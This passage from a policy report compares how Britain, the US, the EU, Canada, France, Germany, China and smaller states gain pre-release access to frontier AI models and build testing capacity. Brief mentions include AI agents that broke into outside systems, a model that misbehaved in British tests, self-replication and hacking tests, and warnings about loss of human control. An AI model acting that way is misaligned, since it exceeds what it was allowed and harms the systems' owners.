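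It is unclear how far the companies complied. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add others. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI would not comment. The institute could presumably still buy access to models on general sale, but it lost early access, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards.

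The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest models. In November it had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before the model's release.

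Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. It was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which the institute had been without since 1 September, nearly six weeks before the reversal. Nobody has publicly explained the reversal. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and came two days after Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. British lobbying may also have helped, though it had achieved little in June.

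### Did the host state decide?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected Britain's position to get worse. He thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy that relies on Britain's AI testing institute for more than two years "is unserious".

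If the host state decides who can test a model, developers would not share one over Washington's objection, and access would return once the objection ended. Nothing public in 2026 contradicts either prediction. Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June and restored their access when the controls ended. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a request from the American government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first American request to restrict a model before its launch. British testing of new models resumed after the October reversal.

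McBride's gloomier forecast has been less accurate so far. Within five weeks of the reversal, the institute was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model. But his forecast covers two years, and the White House could repeat its request at any time.

Host-state control explains less well what companies did when Washington had no known objection. As far as is known, nobody told Anthropic in April to give London, but not Brussels, access to Mythos Preview. The export order can explain only 18 days of ENISA's wait, and the agency waited another ten weeks for Mythos 5 after the order ended.

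The White House may have held ENISA back less visibly, through the disputed approval of partner lists that CNBC reported in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* linked this approval to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. But ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra by the time Mythos 5 arrived, which is odd if the White House was blocking foreign agencies in general.

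British testers' access to GPT-6 Astra also casts doubt on the official's claim of a consistent policy. They had the model before its release, about three weeks before the White House request became public. American testers may have finished with it first. If they had not, the rule was newer or looser than the official suggested.

### Did the European market decide?

The EU had worse access to Anthropic's new models than Britain every time until September, when neither had access to Mythos 5.1. The market view predicts that the EU's access should be at least as good as Britain's, because Britain has a much smaller market and no power to demand a model.

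Regnier's promise in May gave the market view a more specific prediction, that access would follow once the enforcement powers began on 2 August. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 within six weeks of that date. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and the Commission is not known to have used Article 92, its power to evaluate a model itself. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" for the access. The model it got was no longer the newest.

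A supporter of the market view could answer that both companies made offers in May and June because they anticipated August. This is plausible, since a legal power can influence companies without being used, and nothing in the public record rules it out. The explanation fits OpenAI's quick offer better than Anthropic's slow delivery.

Some companies may avoid showing models to a government that can punish them. This fear of regulation would explain why Anthropic shared Mythos with Britain in April and withheld it from the EU, but OpenAI approached the Commission despite facing the same European law. The fear may have affected which agency got the models, since ENISA cannot use what it learns to impose a fine, though it could pass its findings to the Commission.

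Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested a British version of this argument after Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before, so British speech rules did not deter every developer. Washington then reversed its position in October, though Parliament had not rewritten the law on online speech in the intervening 17 days.

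### Trusted or merely useful?

Britain got no exemption in June, even though it should have benefited most from trust in a government's security. It is one of America's closest intelligence allies, and its institute had just finished testing the two models in question. In September the White House again put Britain behind American testers, although its stated concern was unprotected American systems, not British leaks.

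The July accident may also have damaged Anthropic's trust in the institute, since its Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests by the time Mythos 5.1 came out, so it could have done less with the model. But Anthropic has not given this as a reason, and limiting the launch to American organisations suggests that the US government is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in the same British tests, yet OpenAI lent the institute a stronger model about five weeks later.

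Trust doesn't explain the EU's long wait any better. It is hard to believe that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was a greater risk than every one of the 150 organisations that Anthropic had already given access, even though its work with 27 governments may have made it look risky.

The value of the tests to developers best explains what happened in the spring. Anthropic says it uses outside evaluators' findings when making decisions about risk and launches. Good results are also useful publicity. When it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company could point to thousands of hours of attacks by the American government, the UK institute and others. According to Quartz, none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards across many tasks. A developer free to choose would want the most skilled testers first, so it would favor the UK over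 the EU.

If this reading is right, we should also expect a developer to fight to keep good testers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". But Anthropic did not object in public. It had other testers examine the model and launched it. British testing was evidently useful to the company but not essential.

ENISA is not known for testing frontier AI, so OpenAI more likely shared its models with the agency to gain goodwill in Brussels, and perhaps business in European capitals, than to get useful tests.

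The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the US government can veto who tests new models, and developers are free to choose when it doesn't. Their choices depend on who can help them, and in OpenAI's case probably also on whom it wants to please. This explanation rests on two companies and about seven launches, so a different choice by Google, for example, could change it considerably.

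### What would settle it

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The EU already has a version of that power under Article 92, and a contested use of it would show how effective it is.

Mythos 5.1 would have made a good case because Anthropic supplies its models in Europe through an Irish company, so the Commission has a firm within its jurisdiction to send the demand to. Mythos 5.1 also has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which is on general sale. The Commission could argue that the model is already on the European market and that its evaluators need the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it never offered that version to Europeans.

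A dispute would be most revealing if the US government told Anthropic to refuse to hand over a model. A quick handover with no American objection would show only that the law works when the host state doesn't mind. If the US did object, Anthropic would have to choose between a heavy European fine and trouble with the government that took its models offline in June. If it handed over the model, the EU would have shown a kind of leverage that nobody saw in 2026. If it refused and the Commission gave way, Article 92 would look much weaker against a determined host state.

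If a developer delayed a launch or argued publicly for keeping the British testers the next time the White House asked it to bypass the UK institute, that would suggest it values their testing. Neither company is known to have done either in September.

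## Countries that had the ingredients but built little or built differently

Most of the evidence so far comes from Britain and the United States, the two governments best known for testing unreleased models. Both have leading researchers, experienced security agencies and plenty of money, so studying only these two countries can't show which of these factors explains the testing. Canada also has all three, but there is no public record of Canadian officials testing a frontier model before its release.

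We can show that a cause is unnecessary by finding a government that examines frontier AI without it. Britain, for example, tests models without any legal power to demand them. To show that a cause isn't sufficient, we need countries that had it and still didn't build the capacity to examine frontier AI. Canada, France, Germany and China are good places to look because each had several of the proposed causes at once.

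### Canada pays for research

Canada can fairly claim to have helped invent modern AI. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in June 2026, makes that claim and also counts Canada among the few countries with a frontier model company. That company is Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells to businesses and governments. Calling Cohere a frontier company is generous, since it made none of the models that governments were competing to test in 2026. But Canada does have a serious developer, famous researchers and a place in the Five Eyes.

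The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) received C$27 million of the safety institute's initial C$50 million under an agreement that runs from November 2024 until March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. One team is building a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and another is studying the risks of companion chatbots.

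The other C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year for five years, has to cover everything else, including the institute's own office and 13 projects at the National Research Council. At the Institute for Progress's American rates, each year's money would pay for about nine technical staff and no computing. Canadian salaries are lower, so it could perhaps cover a few more. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes a dedicated office that handles policy coordination and international work, but gives no headcount.

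The institute covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu in a joint evaluation of how models perform in different languages. CIFAR's programme also supported a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Both projects are useful, but neither seems to have needed early access or a secure facility. In July 2026 the institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

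A mass shooting led to the best-known dealings between Canada's AI safety institute and a frontier developer. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, met OpenAI's chief executive in March. On 10 April he announced that the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Later that month he said the process wasn't finished, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

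Public anger gave Canada some leverage over an American company, at least for a few weeks. But a company's protocols only describe how it handles risk. Lawyers and policy staff can review those descriptions, but testing an unreleased model requires engineers, and most of the engineers Canada funded worked in universities.

The choice seems to have been deliberate. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* describes the institute's role as funding research and informing policy, with no regulatory authority. Britain and the United States, however, set up theirs partly to test models, according to The Logic. Having so many talented academics may even have encouraged Canada's choice. CIFAR already ran the national AI research strategy, so giving it more money was much easier than creating a team of government testers.

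The Canadian government was also less interested in severe risks than the British government was in 2023. In 2025 Canada planned to prioritise AI's economic potential and had not said whether it would revive an earlier AI bill, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. In its AI strategy, the government has since promised the institute another C$50 million, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy also provides C$130 million for turning research into businesses, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026).

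The clearest sign of Canada's priorities came in October, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. That is up to 16 times the institute's two C$50 million commitments combined, though Canada will own shares in return. The conditions in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) include at least 1,000 technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure. On safety, Cohere only has to "keep working with" the institute. For that much money, the government could probably have asked for early access to every new model, which would have given its testers some practice.

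Carney has become more visibly concerned about frontier AI, and in September he signed an international call for control of frontier models. In November Canada joined five other states and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Paris Call, in which the companies agree to allow some independent testing. Nichols (2026) cautions in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

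Canada still relies on others to do the testing. When Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on 13 October, they described it as combining Canadian research with British expertise in evaluation, and said they would start by "exploring" coordinated evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bello's *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* (2026) urged Canada and the EU to jointly demand to see unreleased models.

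### France connects what it already has

France has Mistral and strong AI research, and the state put €1.1 billion into the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy, according to an audit on the government site Vie publique. In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, though governments there talked more about adopting AI than about its dangers.

A week before the leaders arrived, the government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. France's defence and national security secretariat leads it, as Indiplomacy reports. INESIA has four members, and each already had a job:

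- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory

One of the two official arguments for this design is trust. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said the institute would help France understand AI models so that everyone could use them with confidence. A government dossier from that May, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), also links INESIA to public trust.

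France also already had the specialists, and INESIA's mission was to bring them together, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*. This was a reasonable approach because LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations, according to LNE (2025). Few countries had a public laboratory with a similar record, and a new agency would have competed with it for staff.

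Another reason is probably legal. The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models, so a French regulator for Mistral or OpenAI would have had little to enforce. France needed people who could advise its government and perhaps help the Commission, and a network of existing bodies can do that fairly cheaply.

LNE's 1,500 evaluations covered language, images and robotics, and many must date from before chatbots were widely used. Checking whether a system translates accurately is a very different job from finding out whether a model can take over a company network. ANSSI has people who understand network attacks and Inria has people who understand models, but they all have other work. If a developer offered a model for four days, somebody would have to get four employers to release staff to test it.

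Mistral doesn't give France much practice with the most dangerous models either, because the company is smaller than the American leaders. Many of its models are open-weight, so other governments can test those as easily as INESIA can.

France's design may work better than its public record suggests. A secretariat responsible for national defence has good reasons to keep results secret, and INESIA is less than two years old. But according to the public record, France had researchers, a developer, security agencies and money, and still did not get early access to the American models.

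### Germany leaves frontier models to Brussels

Germany has a bigger economy than Britain or France, many industrial companies that will depend on AI and, by Stanford's count, more AI authors and inventors than Britain. But it has no seat of its own in the international network of safety institutes, which includes ten jurisdictions according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. France belongs both separately and through the EU, so EU membership did not prevent Germany from joining.

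Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) studies the security of language models, among many other things. The government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, for the main national role under the AI Act. That role mostly concerns AI in particular products and uses, and Germany's manufacturers care a lot about how the agency carries it out.

Germany can influence the Commission's supervision of general-purpose models through the AI Board and by lending experts to the AI Office, but it can't use the Act to demand access to a frontier model for itself. It could still ask for access, as Britain does.

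Germany has even less of a domestic AI developer than Canada or France. Aleph Alpha, once its best-known hope for a national AI champion, announced in April 2026 that it would merge with Cohere, according to *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (Karadeglija, 2026). The German retail group Schwarz is among Cohere's private investors.

Leaving frontier model testing to the EU makes some sense, since 27 national testing teams would compete for the same few people. But the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, so Germany depends on a team that is short of testers. It is hard to tell whether anyone in the German government weighed that risk. The BSI or the intelligence services may do more than they publish, which makes Germany a weaker test of the explanations than Canada.

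### China spreads the work around

China is the clearest example of how a strong state with its own AI developers won't necessarily examine them. Its leaders have also talked about the danger. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) takes this as evidence that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

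They also find that the preparations are still underdeveloped. A standards committee and the national computer emergency team have published a framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but companies don't have to follow it. The filing and security assessment that China requires before a public launch deal mainly with content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that regulators don't yet do so.

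Several organisations do parts of the job.

| Body | Relation to government | Published work on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Government-affiliated research institute | Tests of 15 code-writing models (November 2025) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Non-profit research laboratory with state support | Risk framework, written with Concordia AI (July 2025) |
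| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutions that represents China abroad | Hosted an update of companies' safety commitments (July 2025) |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Research institute that works with official bodies | Co-led a study of 24 countries' preparedness (November 2026) |

CAICT's work is the closest to the British kind of test. Its researchers examined 15 models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and judged two to be high risk. One concern was how often untrained people could get a model to produce complete attack code, which is similar to what Western institutes measure in uplift studies. The companies are Chinese and two are known for releasing weights, so the test doesn't show that CAICT can get a model before its launch.

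The Shanghai framework is more ambitious on paper, but it is voluntary. It defines "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections, and "red lines", where the developer might have to stop developing or releasing a model. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and the framework names specific question sets for testing biological knowledge. The laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and also builds its own models, so the laboratory is not purely an outside examiner.

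The Association also works through persuasion. In December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance, seventeen companies committed to safety measures including red teaming and testing before release. At the Association's session in Shanghai the following July, they also promised to strengthen their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The companies run the tests themselves and can keep the results private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing what it found.

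Beijing-AISI's recent contribution was a study of governments' public documents, although its name suggests a counterpart to the UK institute. The World Internet Conference lists CAICT staff and several Chinese AI companies among the study's contributors, a small example of how closely officials, researchers and developers work together in China. This closeness probably makes informal access easy, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell who is checking whom.

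A Chinese ministry could almost certainly get an unreleased Chinese model if it asked, because no developer there could safely refuse. But there is no public evidence that officials routinely request such models and test them for severe risks. China's security services may do so in secret, so China can't be counted as a clear failure.

### Comparing the seven explanations

The grid covers these four countries, plus Britain, the United States and the EU. It leaves out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, whose institutes have specialised in narrower work. "Money" means the government could afford a serious testing team. Counting only money it gave to testers would be nearly circular, since a testing budget is part of what we are trying to explain. The marks are judgments, and some are close calls.

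| | Attention to catastrophic risk | Hosts frontier developers | Market and legal powers | Money | Flexible hiring | Security agencies | Local talent | Public record of testing unreleased frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| US | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Yes |
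| EU | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | No |
| Canada | Partial | Partial | Absent | Present | Unknown | Present | Present | No |
| France | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Unknown | Present | Present | No |
| Germany | Unknown | Absent | Partial | Present | Unknown | Present | Present | No |
| China | Present | Present | Present | Present | Unknown | Present | Present | Unclear |

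Money, security agencies and local talent may well be necessary, since both countries with a clear record of testing have them. They are not sufficient, because Canada, France and Germany have them too but lack such a record. Something else must explain why the UK tests models and Canada doesn't.

A government doesn't need legal power over developers to examine their models, as Britain shows, and four months of enforcement in Brussels suggest that such power isn't enough either, at least not quickly. A government also doesn't need to be the developers' main host to get models, but it may need to be to keep access when the American government objects, a distinction that a yes-or-no column doesn't capture. China might show that hosting developers isn't enough, but we would first have to know that its security services aren't testing the models.

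The comparison between Britain and Canada is the strongest evidence that political attention to catastrophic risk matters. The two countries have the same marks in five of the other six columns, and the sixth, hiring rules, is unknown for Canada. But attention wasn't sufficient in the EU, where equally worried leaders created a regulator. At most, attention seems to be needed alongside money and talent, in a government that decides to do the testing itself.

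The grid leaves out the decision to test models, which may matter more than some of the columns. Canada told its institute to fund research, France told INESIA to coordinate, and the EU told the AI Office to enforce a law. None of these bodies failed at testing models, the job Britain gave its institute, because nobody had made it their main job. But saying that Britain tests models because it decided to doesn't explain very much.

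Timing is another possible cause outside the seven. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, a year before Canada and more than a year before France. The Logic reported in 2024 that leading developers wanted the institutes to work together so that companies would not have to submit models to each one. If developers want only one or two government testers, the first competent institutes have a large advantage, and a later one could do everything right and still not get a model to test.

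The grid covers only seven governments, which is too few to settle much of this, because seven causes that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways. The governments aren't independent cases either. France and Germany share EU law, and Canada may have built less because it expected to learn from Britain. Carney's record in late 2026 might justify changing Canada's mark for attention from "partial" to "present", which would remove the main difference between Canada and Britain. One could reply that the worry came two years after Canada had designed its institute, and that the extra C$50 million has not had time to produce any testers.

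## What happened to capacity when governments changed

The British testing institute grew after Rishi Sunak lost office to Keir Starmer in July 2024. The American center is harder to judge. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, it got access to more models, but its budget stayed small and its leadership kept changing. The British growth is evidence against the idea that a leader's worry about catastrophic risk keeps a testing institute going, since both institutes should then have declined. If money, talent and the developers' location matter more, the elections should have made little difference.

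| Date | UK institute: staff | UK institute: yearly budget | US center: staff | US center: yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30+ technical researchers (May) | About £50m | Unknown | Up to $10m |
| 2025 | Unknown | £66m (2025/26) | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2026 | 100+ technical staff, about 200 in all | £60m planned for 2026/27, plus a share of a new £120m | 34 | About $15m |

### Britain under Starmer

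In August 2024 Starmer's ministers shelved £1.3 billion of AI and computing projects they had inherited, saying the Conservatives had announced them without setting the money aside. But they kept the institute and raised its budget by about a third. Its technical staff more than tripled in roughly two years.

According to Beaumont, the government also had general agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere by the end of 2025, each of which included commitments to work with the institute. A minister who wanted to wind the institute down would have had to explain the decision to three companies with which the government was trying to do other business.

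Attention had not disappeared, though. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the government's approach as focused on growth, but credits it with important steps on national security. Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, was warning about loss of human control in early 2025. Britain is therefore a case in which the prime minister had other priorities but a cabinet minister still cared. The budget cut planned for 2026/27 may be a sign that interest was declining.

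Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that November Kyle said the promised law would make their voluntary testing agreements binding. Starmer left office in July 2026 without passing it. Having the institute probably made it easier to wait. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kyle's successor boasted that Britain did not burden business with "unnecessary red tape", then called the institute a "huge advantage". Sunak had made a similar argument for testing models instead of legislating.

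### Burnham's attention came later

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 with no known position on AI. Naughton (2026) joked in *The six principles of AI* that if Burnham had thought about AI, he was keeping it to himself. Whittle (2026) pointed out in *Manchesterism is the missing piece of a national AI policy* that Burnham did not mention AI in a major speech on his plans for government shortly before he took office.

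Burnham inherited a working institute. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, credit several Conservative and Labour governments with building British capacity over three years. Burnham promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet. The new government also replaced the institute's parent department with a larger one covering business and trade, without visible interruption to testing.

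The government announced more money after AI agents broke into outside systems during the summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and to a team that would respond to incidents involving agents. In October HM Treasury announced the institute's extra £120 million, for testing new systems and developing technical standards. That would raise the planned budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two.

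Other figures from the Budget make the increase look larger than it was. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. Burnham's office cites £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, of which the institute's share is less than a quarter.

Ministers also had to defend the institute's access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan lobbied privately before the White House reversed its ban in October. If so, the institute may still need a minister to lobby the American government, even though it no longer needs a prime minister to recruit its staff.

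On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they warned him that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will consistently do what its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on more capable systems. The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction.

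De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser. Sunak's worry helped create the institute, which three years later contributed to the worries of Burnham, a prime minister from another party. Attention is therefore a poor predictor on its own, because a government that can test models gets alarming results that a government without testers never sees. Other things also influenced Burnham. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he suspected that AI had helped attackers who had just hit the work and pensions department. The Budget money came a month before the letter.

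### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the summit is due that November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
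- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrail on independent checks would matter most for governments' ability to examine models, but the announcement doesn't specify who the experts would be or whether a developer could refuse them. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's tests. The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

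The compact would need American support to cover most frontier developers. Trump has praised the industry's self-policing, so a text that the US could sign might require little more than companies already do. The institute is more likely to benefit from Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee restores something like the direct access to the prime minister that the original taskforce had.

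### Washington after January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up separately, but its voluntary work no longer had the support of a legal requirement for developers to report.

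The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news reports said that its parent agency, NIST, was preparing to dismiss up to 500 employees, mostly recent hires. The institute was especially exposed because it was little more than a year old. NIST did cut jobs, though apparently far fewer than 500, and there is no public count of the model testers who lost theirs.

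The leadership became less stable in 2026, after the institute had become the US center. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, leaving the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, to run the center as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials, almost a tenth of the staff, out of the center (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

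Britain's institute has also had three directors: Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont and de Zoete. But Ian Hogarth has chaired it throughout, and unlike the US center, it has kept publishing. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the center's informal reporting to the White House could lead officials to mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase its funding.

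Congress had already capped the budget under Biden, so Trump isn't to blame for its small size. The more recent complaint is about staff expertise. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding that expertise now.

The US government neglected the center it had created to test frontier AI, but it did more testing overall, through the center's new agreements with developers and the NSA's classified tests.

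### A "hoax" and a testing programme

Trump has called existential risk from AI, the danger that it could wipe out humanity, a "hoax", but officials in his government still expanded testing. This refutes a narrow version of the case for political attention, which holds that officials will expand testing only if the president believes in that risk.

A broader version of the claim is still defensible, since catastrophic risk also includes major cyberattacks, and Mythos had alarmed American officials shortly before the new agreements. But this version explains less, because if any fear of serious cyberattacks counts, most governments with a security service qualify, including many that have never tested an unreleased model.

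The president's beliefs may have had more effect on which dangers the center studied. The examples in its 2025 mandate did not include loss of control, which the British institute has studied under all three prime ministers. This difference may be narrowing, as the White House told ABC News that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

Trump inherited a testing institute from an administration that worried about catastrophe, and renegotiating its agreements with developers was much easier than inventing the arrangement. His record therefore does not show that a government could start such an institute without that worry.

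### Starting an institute and keeping one

Britain started its institute out of concern about catastrophe and a wish to lead. After that, a regular budget, experienced staff and developers who were used to working with the institute kept it going through two changes of prime minister. In the United States, hosting the developers and having the NSA seem to have sustained the government's access to models, but they did not give the center a secure budget or a lasting director. Strong structural advantages can therefore preserve a government's access without keeping its main testing body stable.

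Both comparisons are limited because models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, which gave every government new reasons to test them. The British institute might have declined under Starmer if progress had stalled, and the US center might have lost even its modest role without Mythos. A few years of slow progress would better test whether these bodies can keep their capacity when governments pay less attention to AI, but neither has been through such a period.

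### What a law would protect

Ministers could close the UK institute without asking Parliament, because no statute established it. A founding law would make that harder, but it would not guarantee money or good staff. NIST has had a statutory basis since 1901 and still lost staff in 2025.

A power to demand access to models would change more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of this power as one of ten gaps in British AI safety. The others include the absence of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. But the committee accepts that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, as the EU does, but that would not have helped much in September, when the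 White House wanted to delay pre-release tests of models.

The human rights committee also called for an AI bill and a new regulator in its report, published on 14 September. The report mainly covers discrimination, privacy and redress, with examples such as the profiling of prisoners. A regulator designed to address those harms could do useful work without ever examining an unreleased model. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office, but the government's immediate plans are to change a cyber security bill.

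A bill to put the US center into law has support from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year until fiscal 2032, less than the $27 million the White House requested for fiscal 2027. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would exceed the British institute's planned £60 million. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so the center would still depend on each year's budget.

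Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so Obernolte's would have to start again. Its unanimous vote suggests it could return quickly, unless it is delayed by a larger dispute. Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, are also drafting a package that would give the center legal status and override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious.

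Trump could veto either measure, but he would find it harder to veto a general spending bill over a provision that gave the center more money or required it to publish. Hearings don't need his signature, and Democratic committee chairs could use them to press the question of why the center stopped publishing, which members of Congress began asking in August.

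## How smaller institutes specialise

South Korea's safety institute has less than a third of the $20 million a year proposed for the US center. A team with that little money can't test for every serious risk. Supporters of specialising think it should become the best at one kind of test that larger institutes neglect, then trade its results for early access to models and for information it couldn't gather alone.

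Developers seem to care about quality. In 2024, some laboratories told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. The think tank described this evidence as anecdotal, and Britain also benefited from being good at tests that developers already wanted.

A small institute can make this trade only if its results are reliable enough to act on and developers or larger institutes want them and can't easily get them elsewhere. It also has to build its reputation on models it can already obtain, because it can't gain early access through work that requires early access.

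Language testing looks promising by these standards. In the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind much of Singapore's AI testing, argues that no single party can test models across so many languages and cultures. Teams in London and Kenya can both download open-weight models. The London team could hire Kiswahili speakers, but the Kenyan team already has them, along with people who know what is illegal or insulting in Nairobi.

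| Institute | Staff | Money | Specialism | Known use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Unknown | S$50m set-up grant (2022) | Languages and cultures; AI in finished products | Eight partners joined its ten-language test |
| Japan | 31 (April 2026) | ¥8.8bn in extra funds (fiscal 2025) | Guides and standards | Singapore's test included Japanese prompts |
| South Korea | Six safety evaluators (2026) | ₩8.9bn (2026) | Korean-language tests; technical work under a new AI law | Results in joint tests |
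| Australia | Unknown | A$29.9m in total (2025) | Not yet clear | Mandarin results in a joint test |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | University research; Indian languages | Unknown |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Kiswahili | Results in a joint test |

### Singapore tests languages and finished products

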